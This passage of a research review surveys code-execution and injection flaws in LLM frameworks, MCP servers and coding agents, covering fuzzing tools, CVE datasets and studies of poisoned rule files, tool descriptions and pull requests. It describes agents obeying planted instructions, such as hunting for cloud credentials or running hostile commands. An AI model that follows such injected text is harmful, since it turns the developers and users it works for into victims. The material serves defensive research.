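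This shortcut let LLMSmith search LangChain's more than 1,600 Python files in 4.4 seconds, while PyCG, an existing call-graph tool, had produced no result after 24 hours. LLMSmith extracted 51 call chains, which led the team to 20 vulnerabilities in ten of the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt, while the other three needed a doctored file or a direct request to the software's programming interface. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities, and 13 received CVE identifiers.

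The paper gives a false-positive rate of 13.7 per cent in its introduction and 2.0 per cent in its evaluation, probably because the two figures define a false positive differently. The team could use 44 of the 51 chains to run arbitrary code, and the remaining seven make up 13.7 per cent. A single wrong chain would be 2.0 per cent. Some chains were real but harmless, because an outsider could not control what reached the sink or because the framework ran the code in an isolated container.

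A flaw in a framework matters only if applications expose it, so the team searched GitHub for projects that used six of the vulnerable functions, and searched app directories for products with similar descriptions. The searches produced 51 working candidates, 24 with public source code and 27 without. LLMSmith first checked whether each application ran code at all, since a model may invent a plausible result. It prompted each application for results that a model could not work out unaided, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Only 20 applications passed. LLMSmith then tried harmless system commands and tested whether the server could reach the internet.

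The team successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. They could take full control of the server in 14 cases and obtain administrator rights in four of those. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications with public code but only three of the 27 without. Of the 34 applications where the attack failed, 13 were malfunctioning, ten could not execute code, and only two had a recognisable protection, which was to run the generated code in the user's own browser. The researchers had picked the 51 applications because they looked vulnerable, so the one-in-three success rate cannot be generalised to all language-model applications. The results do show that the framework flaws had reached public websites.

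### AgentFuzz and the use of ordinary requests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues dealt with both gaps in the call chain by running the agent with a real model. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a directed fuzzer: it targets particular sinks and repeatedly modifies the inputs that come closest to reaching them. An agent's input has to be a sentence that leads the model to choose a particular tool, so the bit flips and byte changes that conventional fuzzers make are of little use.

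AgentFuzz works in three stages:

1. *Generating requests.* Static analysis finds each sink and traces backwards as far as it can. In the example it recovers only the names `PermissionCheck` and `search`, but these names are informative, since developers usually name a component after its function. AgentFuzz gives them to a language model, which writes an ordinary request that should make the agent choose this tool.
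2. *Choosing the most promising request.* AgentFuzz runs each request, records which functions the agent executed and calculates a score.
3. *Modifying it.* If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the way, AgentFuzz changes the data in the request.

The score in the second stage is

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*.

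*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the executed functions match the target. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of steps left between the execution and the sink, or zero if the call graph contains no route. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same call chain. Suppose one request leads the agent to a similar search tool and gets an *S* of 8, with no known route to `eval`, so it scores 4. Another request reaches `PermissionCheck`, gets an *S* of 10 and stops one step short of `eval`, so it scores 5.5. With these weights, distance adds at most half a point, so the score depends mostly on how well the function names match.

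The third stage also restores the taint trail. In the example, `content` must include the keyword `source_doc`. AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to work out suitable content. It then finds the longest piece of text shared by the request and the argument that the tool received. That piece must be the part of the request that the model passed on, so AgentFuzz puts the new value there. Once the route is open, it inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it reaches the sink.

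The team tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents that offered a web service and had at least 1,000 GitHub stars. These agents contained 828 calls to sinks. AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and a manual review found no false positives. The paper lists 23 CVE identifiers in its abstract and 27 in a later passage. The team then replaced the harmless test values with malicious ones and found that all 34 vulnerabilities were exploitable, although exploiting five of them required escaping a sandbox.

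The number of flaws AgentFuzz missed is less certain. The paper reports 97 per cent recall, but measures it only against flaws that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith had found. A more informative check of 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe found one real vulnerability, in which the agent stored the hostile text and executed it during a later exchange. If that rate held for the roughly 800 calls without a reported flaw, about ten more vulnerabilities would remain and recall would be nearer three-quarters, though an estimate based on one case is very rough.

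On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith produced ten true reports and 332 false ones. LLMSmith's developers had published a very different error rate, but they had analysed frameworks and intended a person to check every chain, whereas the AgentFuzz team counted each chain as a reported vulnerability. The false reports still show how much checking LLMSmith leaves to a person. LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws, nine because of indirect calls like the lookup in `TOOLS` and 16 because it searched for only three sink functions.

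### Servers that offer tools to agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a description and the types of argument it accepts. The agent's model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and a function on the server, called the handler, carries out the call. This simplifies the analysis because every handler has a declared entry point. A static analyser can treat the handler's arguments as the source and ignore the model.

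*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces arguments to sinks and works out which published tool contains each suspicious path. It then generates requests in everyday language, runs them through an agent connected to the server and refines them much as AgentFuzz does. It counts a finding only if the request produces an observable effect on the server.

They scanned 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE identifiers when they wrote the paper. One was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer and has about 11,000 GitHub stars. Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted file name could add commands.

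Those 106 findings amount to about one for every 376 repositories. This is a minimum because VIPER-MCP searches for only three kinds of flaw: shell commands built from untrusted text, file paths that lead outside the permitted folder, and server-side request forgery (SSRF), where an attacker makes the server contact an address they choose. It doesn't check for code injection, so a server containing the calculator from the first section would pass. It also excludes tools whose stated purpose is to run commands, and it cannot fully test a server that depends on an unavailable outside service.

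The team measured errors on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such flaws and 130 with known ones. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the sound servers, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. It missed ten of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7 per cent. But VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaw in 67 of those 130 servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, its miss rate on flaws that other people had found would be 16 per cent. That would still be far lower than the miss rates of the two existing scanners in the comparison. One missed 64 per cent of the vulnerable servers and raised false alarms on 43 per cent of the sound ones. The other, from Cisco, missed 73 per cent and raised false alarms on 25 per cent. It judged servers by their tool descriptions and settings, which do not show what the code does with an argument.

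### Flaws that span several tools

Hostile text can also pass through several tools before it reaches a sink. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run code from a stranger's web page. A taint tracker that examines one tool at a time stops tracking the text once the agent saves it to the file.

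*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such sequences. It links two tools if the output of one could serve as the input of the next, or if one stores something that the next can read. A language model discards sequences that no plausible task would require. ChainFuzzer then writes a request for each remaining sequence, runs the agent and repairs the request wherever the agent departs from the plan. In a sample of 200 sequences, this raised the share of runs that completed the sequence from 27 to 95 per cent. Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts a test value, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, and monitors the sink.

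ChainFuzzer tested 20 agent applications with 998 tools and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of the vulnerabilities, 302 required more than one tool. In 140 cases, the test value arrived through outside content, as in indirect prompt injection. In the other 225, it arrived through the user's request.

ChainFuzzer's totals need more caution than those of AgentFuzz or VIPER-MCP. The paper reports no CVE identifiers and gives no false-positive rate for the vulnerabilities. A manual check found 183 of the 200 sampled sequences entirely correct, but it measured only whether the tools really connect. The 365 vulnerabilities end in only 199 tools that contain a sink, so the count must include several routes to the same tool. Some may also be intended behavior, such as an agent downloading and running a script on request. VIPER-MCP's rules would exclude a tool designed to run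 commands. ChainFuzzer gives good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses many routes, but weaker evidence about how many separate defects developers need to fix.

The studies also examined many of the same applications. All but one of ChainFuzzer's 20 applications, OpenClaw, had already appeared in the LLMSmith or AgentFuzz samples. Apart from the MCP scan, most of the evidence therefore comes from a few dozen popular open-source projects, and commercial agents with private code are largely absent.

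### How much the model's refusals matter

An attacker can't exploit a path from prompt to sink if the model refuses to produce the hostile output. In the LLMSmith study, seven of the 16 applications with remote code execution could be exploited with a plain request, seven required wording that overcame the model's instructions or safety training, and two required a way around restrictions on the code. AgentFuzz tested agents running on GPT-4o, and 14 of the 34 flaws it found required such wording. Some developers had relied on the model as their main protection. Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, included an instruction to reject requests that carried security risks, but a check in the code would have been more dependable.

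ChainFuzzer's results come from GPT-5.1, a newer model. A plain hostile value reached the sink in 18.2 per cent of 500 trials, and in only 7 per cent of the code injection trials. When the tool varied the form of the value, the overall rate rose to 88.6 per cent. That rate overstates the chance of success against an untested flaw, because all 500 trials used vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, often using those variations. The 18.2 per cent rate still suggests that a single attempt with a plain value usually fails against this model.

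Models can also hinder attacks without refusing. Sun and colleagues found that an agent's model often cleaned up the arguments it passed on, escaping stray quotation marks and replacing an odd value in a web address with an ordinary number. In one server, VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds of refinement to produce a visible effect. A developer could easily mistake this for input checking, but it is only a tendency of the model and disappears under persistent rewording.

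VIPER-MCP also varied the models on both sides of the attack. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the requests, the tool triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, depending on which of five models controlled the agent under attack. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored them, the tool succeeded on at most two servers, because the model declined to help. The choice of model for the agent made little difference to its safety in this experiment, though other models may behave differently.

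### Operations that no list contains

All these tools start from a list of dangerous functions and cannot detect anything missing from it. LLMSmith's three sinks were too few. VIPER-MCP's list has 367 entries, but the ten servers it missed had kinds of flaws that the list did not cover. Frameworks make the problem harder by wrapping dangerous operations in their own functions or placing them on a remote server whose code the analyst cannot see.

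*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, addresses a related weakness. Despite the title, its method still starts from predefined operations. Cui argues that recognising an operation reveals very little on its own. A search for a call that runs a shell command would treat three tools containing it as identical, even if the first passes the agent's text straight to the call, the second overwrites that text with a constant, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list.

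Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, collects evidence about each sensitive operation, including where its input comes from and whether anything seems to restrict the operation. It identified 23,866 such operations in 67 agent repositories. It found signs that an identifiable input could influence 41 per cent of them, and a possible safeguard for 13 per cent. AgentSecGraph marks these operations for inspection without classifying any as a vulnerability, so the results have no false-positive rate in the usual sense. In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards held in the other 20. The 22 cases were not a random sample, but they show that a raw count of dangerous calls can be misleading.

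A longer list or better context would still not cover harm that involves no dangerous function. If injected text causes an agent to email a confidential file to a stranger, the mail tool works as its developers intended. Whether the call is an attack depends on who wanted the message sent, which the source code doesn't show.

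## Published vulnerabilities in language-model software

A search tool finds only the kinds of flaw its developers anticipated. Public vulnerability databases cover more kinds, because they can list a flaw regardless of how it was found. But their entries seldom state whether an attack involves a language model, so readers have to check the underlying reports.

Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LiLCVE, starting with the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. They looked up each component in three public databases and had 2,888 records after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches to trace how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation.

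The researchers judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to language models and kept 116. In 75 of these, the flaw is in language-model software but the attack doesn't need a model. For example, an ordinary web request might name a file outside the permitted folder. The other 41 flaws need a model in the exploit chain. The researchers left a flaw out of this group if the evidence was insufficient, so 41 is a conservative count.

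The 41 flaws fall into five classes. In 20, the application runs code or an expression the model generated. Seven involve generated database queries, and seven involve tools the model selected or arguments it supplied. In four, an interface displays the model's output unsafely. In the remaining three, the damage occurs in the software that parses the output or passes it on.

### Generated code and expressions

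The vulnerability in LangChain's calculator, CVE-2023-29374, belongs to the largest class. Langroid, another Python framework for language-model applications, contained a less obvious version of the same error. One of its agents answers questions about documents by filling in a query plan, which includes a field for a calculation to perform on a table of data. Langroid passed that field to an evaluation function in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. According to *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could use the field to make the agent run malicious commands on the host.

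Reserving a field for a calculation adds less safety over a free-form script than it appears to, because the field's name doesn't restrict what the model writes there and the evaluator accepted more than arithmetic. Langroid's developers responded by adding warnings to the documentation and cleaning the expression by default, which according to the entry will "tackle the most common attack vectors". The evaluator remains, so an application's safety depends on how complete the cleaning is.

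LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, evaluated expressions with a function named `safe_eval`, which relied mostly on detecting forbidden characters. *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* (Nastaj, 2024) describes a report to huntr in which a short prompt was enough to get code past this filter.

### Generated queries

In a *prompt-to-SQL injection* attack, a prompt leads a model to write a harmful database query, which the application then executes. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined the attack in web applications built with LangChain, tested seven models, and found such applications highly susceptible. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, the attack was possible because the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of statement, although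 the person typing was an outside visitor with no access to the database.

In a conventional SQL injection, the attacker must insert fragments of database syntax into a form. When a language model writes the queries, a visitor can ask in plain language for everything in the users table, and the model writes a correct query for it. The request contains no suspicious characters for a filter to catch. Developers can tell the model never to delete or alter anything, but prompt injection got past such instructions in the study. If the database account lacked permission to read the users table, the database would reject the query regardless of what the model wrote.

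The hostile text can also be in the database already. An attacker might submit a job advertisement that contains an instruction to report that there are no vacancies. Storing the record does no harm, but when another visitor asks about jobs, the model reads it, follows the instruction and hides all the other advertisements. Limiting the database account's permissions would not prevent this, because the database has executed only a legitimate query.

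Other query languages have the same problem. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of flaws in language-model software, cites a LangChain component that wrote queries in Cypher, the language of the Neo4j database, and ran them without validation, so an attacker could steal, change or delete data. Some queries can also affect files outside the database. In LlamaIndex, a generated query could use SQLite's command for attaching another database file to create files of the attacker's choosing on the host (CVE-2024-12911).

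Vanna.AI, a Python library, uses a language model to turn questions in everyday language into database queries. Researchers at JFrog, a software company, expected to find SQL injection there, but *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes a worse flaw they found in the feature that draws charts. By default, after running a query, Vanna asked the model for Python code to plot the results and passed that code to Python's `exec` function.

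The prompt for the chart contained the user's question and the SQL the model had written in the previous step. The researchers' first attempt failed because the model's reply was not valid SQL, so the database rejected it. They then had the model write a valid, harmless query that included their instruction as quoted text. The database accepted the query, and Vanna copied it, instruction included, into the prompt for the chart. The resulting Python code ran on the application's machine, where restrictions on the database account have no effect.

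### Tool calls with an attacker's arguments

Flaws in the third class can be exploited without generated code or queries. mcp-markdownify-server is an MCP server that converts PDFs, web pages, images and other material into Markdown, a simple text format. Its `get-markdown-file` tool returns the contents of a file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker can write a prompt that leads an agent to read any file on the server's host through this tool.

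The tool worked as its name suggests, but it didn't restrict which files a caller could name. The machine's owner could open those files anyway, but an agent can make the same call on the owner's behalf after reading text from a stranger, and the server has no way to distinguish the two cases. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the attacker only needs to influence the file path to get a file read. To steal the contents, the attacker would also need a way to get them out of the agent, such as a tool that sends messages or requests web pages.

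Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found the flaw. When Snyk published *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025), the developers had added a fix to the source code but had not released it, so every version that users could install was vulnerable. The updated entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), lists only versions before 1.0.0 as vulnerable.

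### Output that a browser runs

Cross-site scripting is an old web vulnerability in which a site displays one person's text without neutralising any scripts in it, and another person's browser runs them. A chat interface creates the same risk if it inserts a model's reply into the page as HTML.

LoLLMs, the interface whose calculator Reiner exploited, also had this flaw in how it displayed text (CVE-2024-1602). Nastaj describes a victim who uploads a document from a stranger and asks for a summary. The document contains a script, the model repeats it in the reply, and the victim's browser runs it. LoLLMs also accepted requests from the user's own machine to execute code, so the script could send one and take control of the computer. Nastaj objects to treating this as a case of users attacking themselves, since someone else may have written the document they upload.

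Checking the user's input for scripts would not be a reliable defence, because a model can transform text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat site in which the prompt contained an encoded script and the model decoded it, so only the reply contained code that a browser would run. The application therefore has to neutralise scripts when it displays the reply, whatever the input looked like.

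### Structured output as an executable format

Developers often ask a model for structured output, such as JSON, so that ordinary software can check it before acting on it. This helps only if the software treats the output as data. Several published flaws come from harnesses and libraries that executed part of the output as code.

vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on a server and passes their replies to applications. A tool call leaves the model as text, so vLLM has to recognise the call and convert each argument to the right type, for instance by turning the characters `42` into a number. Its parser for Qwen3-Coder, a model made for programming, used Python's `eval` for this conversion when it didn't recognise an argument's type. As CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory, explains, any authenticated user who could get the model to put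 code in such an argument could run that code on the server.

The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, applied only if the operator had enabled tool calling and chosen this parser. The code ran while vLLM was reading the tool call, even if the tool itself was harmless. An application that checked every tool call against an approved list, or asked a person to confirm it, would therefore have acted too late. A parser that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists could have converted the arguments without evaluating them.

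LangChain's core library had a related problem with saved data. A program serialises an object by writing it out as text, so that it can be stored or sent elsewhere, and later deserialises the text to rebuild the object. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved key, `lc`. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), LangChain's serialising functions did not escape this key in ordinary data, so data containing it was rebuilt as a trusted LangChain object. Cyata, the security company that reported the flaw, noted that a model's output can influence fields that many applications save and reload in this way. The flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years, although LangChain is one of the most closely examined AI frameworks.

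Software was still evaluating supposedly simple fields as code in 2026. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, passed fields from a vector store to Python's `eval`. A vector store is a database that retrieves text by similarity of meaning, and outsiders may have written some of that text. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* summarises Microsoft's account, in which one retrieved document was enough to start a program on the host. The other flaw in the title, CVE-2026-25592, arose because Semantic Kernel let the model call, as a tool, a function that downloads files to the host.

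### How common and how severe these flaws are

Most published flaws in this software are conventional. The 41 exceptions in LiLCVE make up 1.4 per cent of its 2,888 records, but this makes them look rarer than they are, because huntr's list includes general computing frameworks that have little to do with language models. They make up 35 per cent of the 116 flaws that the researchers considered relevant. Wang and colleagues studied 529 flaws in 75 prominent language-model projects and found that 28, or 5.3 per cent, resulted from trusting a model's output, while 130 let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder.

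The count of 28 is probably too low because many reports do not use the weakness category it relies on, which was made for generative AI. Counting by that category would miss three flaws, for example. INCIBE lists the flaw in LangChain's calculator under the general label of injection, while GitHub labelled the Langroid flaw as code injection and the vLLM flaw as unsafe deserialisation.

Flaws that pass through a model tend to be serious. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage results. Scores of 9 or more are critical. Of LiLCVE's 41 model-dependent flaws, 21 (51.2 per cent) are critical, while most flaws in the comparison groups are rated high or medium.

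Much of the difference in severity may come from the type of operation at the end of the chain rather than from the model. About two-thirds of the 41 are injection or command-execution flaws, while the comparison groups contain many flaws that expose a file or exhaust a server's memory, which usually do less damage. A web form connected directly to `eval` would also be critical, even without a model. Ma and colleagues do not compare their 41 flaws with conventional flaws of the same type, so readers can't use their figures to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the interpreter behind it.

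Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that a model usually doesn't create the underlying vulnerability and only carries the attacker's influence to it. CVE-2025-5273 supports their view. Failing to restrict a file path is an old mistake, and LiLCVE would have put it among the 75 conventional cases if the attacker had been able to send the path in an ordinary web request. The model still matters because it determines who can exploit the mistake. A file-reading tool that only the machine's owner can call may do no harm until an agent starts calling it after reading strangers' web pages. Having a model between the input and the vulnerable code may also mislead developers. Vanna's developers passed `exec` the output of a model that had read a visitor's text, though few developers would pass it that text directly.

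Severity scores for the same flaw vary between sources and between versions of CVSS. GitHub gave the Langroid flaw 8.1, or high, under version 4. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-46725*, a copy of the public data, shows that the US standards institute NIST gave it 9.8, or critical, under version 3.1. For the flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, INCIBE lists both a medium 6.5 and a high 8.2, and OSV lists a medium 6.9. Red Hat rates the vLLM flaw below critical in *CVE-2025-9141* because an attacker needs valid login credentials. There are so few cases that if four of the 21 critical flaws were rated high instead, the critical share would fall from 51 to 41 per cent.

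These scores also take little account of whether a model would do what the attacker wants. GitHub's assessment of the Langroid flaw describes the attack as simple and needing no special preconditions, although it works only if a model writes the malicious expression. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application in which an attacker tries to make an agent send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, and found that susceptibility varied substantially across seven models. A critical score therefore indicates how much damage a successful attack would do, but is a poor guide to how often attempts succeed.

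### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues also tested how well AI tools repair these flaws. They combined five repair tools, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models to make 20 configurations. Each received a description of the flaw and had to produce a patch. A patch succeeded only if the software still built, resisted every attack in a set of security tests and passed every test of its normal functions. The security tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, which is suitable because a good repair should hold even after an attacker has fooled the model.

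On average, the configurations repaired 25.8 per cent of the model-dependent flaws and 36.6 per cent of the conventional flaws in the same kind of software. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired the most model-dependent flaws, 22 of 41. Success rates pooled across all 20 configurations differed greatly among the five classes. The number of attempts per flaw varies because two of the tools handle only Python.

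| Class | Flaws | Repair attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | 400 | 135 | 34% |
| Generated queries | 7 | 132 | 16 | 12% |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | 116 | 12 | 10% |
| Output rendering | 4 | 64 | 5 | 8% |
| Output parsing or dispatch | 3 | 60 | 33 | 55% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws involving generated code are easier to repair because the dangerous call is explicit and in one place. A tool can start from a call such as `eval`. The same may be true of parser flaws, though three are too few to establish a pattern. The paper's overall totals for four configurations do not match its counts by class, but the discrepancies cancel out across the experiment.

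The configurations produced 469 unsuccessful patches. Of these, 339 (72.3 per cent) met only one of the two main requirements: 219 kept the software working but left it open to attack, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate function.

The LlamaIndex flaw with the attached database file illustrates the second kind of failure. One repair tool rejected any generated SQL query that contained dangerous words. This blocked the attack, but it also blocked harmless queries that used a word like "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that allows or blocks each action as the database prepares to carry it out, so their fix blocks attaching a file but still allows "attach" as a name.

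The repair tool failed in the opposite way on a rendering flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models. It neutralised HTML at the point where the program normally converts messages for display, which stopped three variants of the attack. But messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that step and reached the browser unchanged. The developers' patch cleaned every message at the last point before display. In both cases, the successful fix was at the sink, so it did not depend on predicting what a model might write.

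It is less clear how much of the 10.8-point difference comes from the model's involvement. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42 per cent lower for the model-dependent flaws. Adjusting separately for the repair tool, programming language, severity or year made little difference. Adjusting for all the factors together left the odds only 22 per cent lower, and the paper gives no margin of error for this estimate. The model-dependent flaws may simply require more work, since their correct patches had a median of 43 changed lines, against 14 for the others.

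### Bounties and voluntary disclosure

Vulnerability databases contain only the flaws that people chose to look for and report. Wang and colleagues took 397 of their 597 candidate records from the bug-bounty platform huntr, and LiLCVE's list of components comes entirely from huntr. Bounty hunters have good reason to choose projects that pay, have public code and have flaws that can be demonstrated on a laptop. Commercial assistants with private code are missing from LiLCVE and were largely missing from the program-analysis studies.

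Four projects, AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle, account for about a third of the reported flaws that Wang and colleagues studied (178 of 529). The records don't show whether these projects have unusually weak code or attracted more people looking for flaws. Similarly, a component with no entries is not necessarily safe, because it may have received little scrutiny.

Bounties may also affect severity. If serious flaws earn more, hunters will spend more time on operations like `exec` and less on subtle misuse of a tool. This would increase both the number of generated-code flaws in LiLCVE and the share of them that are critical. The comparison with the 75 conventional flaws is somewhat less exposed to this bias because those flaws come from the same list of components. Hunters may still have searched for the two kinds of flaw differently.

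The handling of a report is also partly voluntary. JFrog reported the Vanna flaw, and the maintainer published a guide to using the library more safely in response. Another researcher, Tong Liu, had found the flaw independently and reported it through huntr, so it has two CVE numbers, CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826. Anyone who counts CVE numbers without reading the reports will count it twice. Such counts can also miss flaws, because a developer who fixes one quietly may leave no record.

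Publishing a flaw doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Wang and colleagues found available fixes for 300 of the 529 flaws they studied and judged 8 per cent of those fixes ineffective, which led to 34 recurring vulnerabilities. A published entry also doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw against a real target. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* scores the Semantic Kernel flaw 9.9 out of 10 but states that nobody had exploited it and that exploitation was unlikely.

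## Controlled attacks on coding agents

A vulnerability entry shows that an attack can work, but seldom how often a model would comply. To measure this, researchers plant hostile instructions in a test project, give a coding agent an ordinary task and calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Overall rates for coding agents range from zero to almost 95 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences between the experiments, including where the hostile text enters and what the agent may do without asking.

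### Where outside text enters

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an open-source project. The work has five steps, and the agent repeats the last four until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

1. *Load the instructions.* The harness builds a prompt from the vendor's instructions, the repository's rule file and a description of each tool. A rule file is a text file, such as `AGENTS.md`, whose instructions the harness loads automatically. Whoever controls the repository can write that file, and whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools.
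2. *Read.* The agent opens source files and perhaps an issue, a bug report or request that outsiders can usually post.
3. *Propose a command.* The model outputs a tool call, for example one that runs the tests. Depending on the settings, the harness carries it out, blocks it or asks the developer.
4. *Run it.* The command runs with whatever privileges the agent has. A tool call or a file edit can also trigger a lifecycle hook, a shell command that the harness's configuration ties to that event.
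5. *Read the result.* The harness adds the command's output to the prompt.

An attacker can inject instructions into the model's context through rule files and tool descriptions before the task begins, and through issues, files and tool results during the task. Hooks bypass the model because the harness runs their commands directly, so those commands would run even if the model ignored every injected instruction.

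### Rule files and tool descriptions

Developers often download rule files written by strangers to get better results from a coding assistant. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIShellJack, a framework for testing what a hostile rule file can do. It contains 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods intruders use. The team tested two assistants that work inside code editors, Cursor (version 1.2.2) and GitHub Copilot (version 1.102), on five real codebases. In each test, the framework loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the assistant a normal task and recorded the commands the assistant executed.

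Success rates ranged from 41 to 84 per cent. The attacks worked with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's automatic model selection, and success rates were similar across programming languages. Newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor has gone through several versions.

Developers of the browser exploits had to predict the exact bytes a compiler would emit, whereas someone attacking a coding assistant can supply just a goal and let the assistant work out the commands. In one test, an injected instruction told the assistant to find cloud credentials. The assistant began by searching the whole file system, then narrowed the search to the user's home directory for efficiency. Removing the assistant's terminal did not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could still write the harmful operation into source code that the developer would later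 run.

Tool descriptions can carry attacks in a similar way, since they also enter the prompt before the task. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, attacked six coding agents and a chat program through an MCP server they controlled. The user asked for a maze game. In the first version of the attack, the tool's description contained an instruction to run a hostile command as part of its initialisation. In the second, the description mainly served to make the model call the tool, and the tool's result contained the instruction to run the command. The researchers made ten manual attempts with each combination of agent and model. The table shows the number of successes for three of the six models, first with the description alone and then with the hostile result as well.

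| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 3.20.8 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 8 | 0, then 0 |
| Cursor 1.4.5 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 9 | 0, then 9 |
| Trae 2.0.12 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 8 | 0, then 2 |
| Windsurf 1.12.2 | 0, then 6 | 10, then 10 | 0, then 5 |
| Copilot 1.103.1 | 3, then 10 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 4 |
| Claude Code 1.0.81 | 0, then 9 | not available | not available |

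The description alone failed every time in 14 of these 16 combinations, but adding the hostile result made all but one of them exploitable. The paper's summary overstates the description-only attack in Trae, marking it as consistently observed when its highest success rate there was two in ten, with Grok 4.

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded nine times out of ten in Cursor and never in Cline, so the harness matters as well as the model. The second attack succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4 than against its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in all four agents that offered both models. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's greater skill at completing multi-step tasks, so a higher success rate does not necessarily mean that a model is easier to deceive. All the models in the study now have newer successors.

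Another weakness in Cline's design was that the model filled in the command tool's field for whether a command needed the user's approval. When the user had turned on automatic approval, an attacker who could influence the command could also influence whether Cline asked the user before running it.

These attacks assume an attacker with strong advantages. Someone must already have connected the attacker's server to the agent, and the researchers adapted the attack to each agent's hidden instructions, which they had extracted first.

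### Pull requests and issues

Many projects now run coding agents without a developer present. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions (2026)* describes how such workflows combine the maintainers' instructions with issue text, comments, logs and other material into one task for the agent.

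An outsider can put hostile text in the description of a pull request, where the agent treats it as material from a user. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, found a more serious route, in which the outsider adds a rule file to the proposed change. The workflow downloads the changed version of the project, and the agent loads the new rule file as trusted instructions before it starts the review, even though nobody has accepted the change.

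The team tested such attacks by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They tried eleven scenarios on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each scenario five times. An attack might aim to expose a credential or make the reviewer miss malicious code. Where possible, the team used GitHub's programming interface to check the repository's state. A language model judged the quality of reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

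Every provider was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations tested, and two of the rule-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. On GitHub, each scenario gave the same result in all five runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which configurations are vulnerable than of how often a random attempt would succeed.

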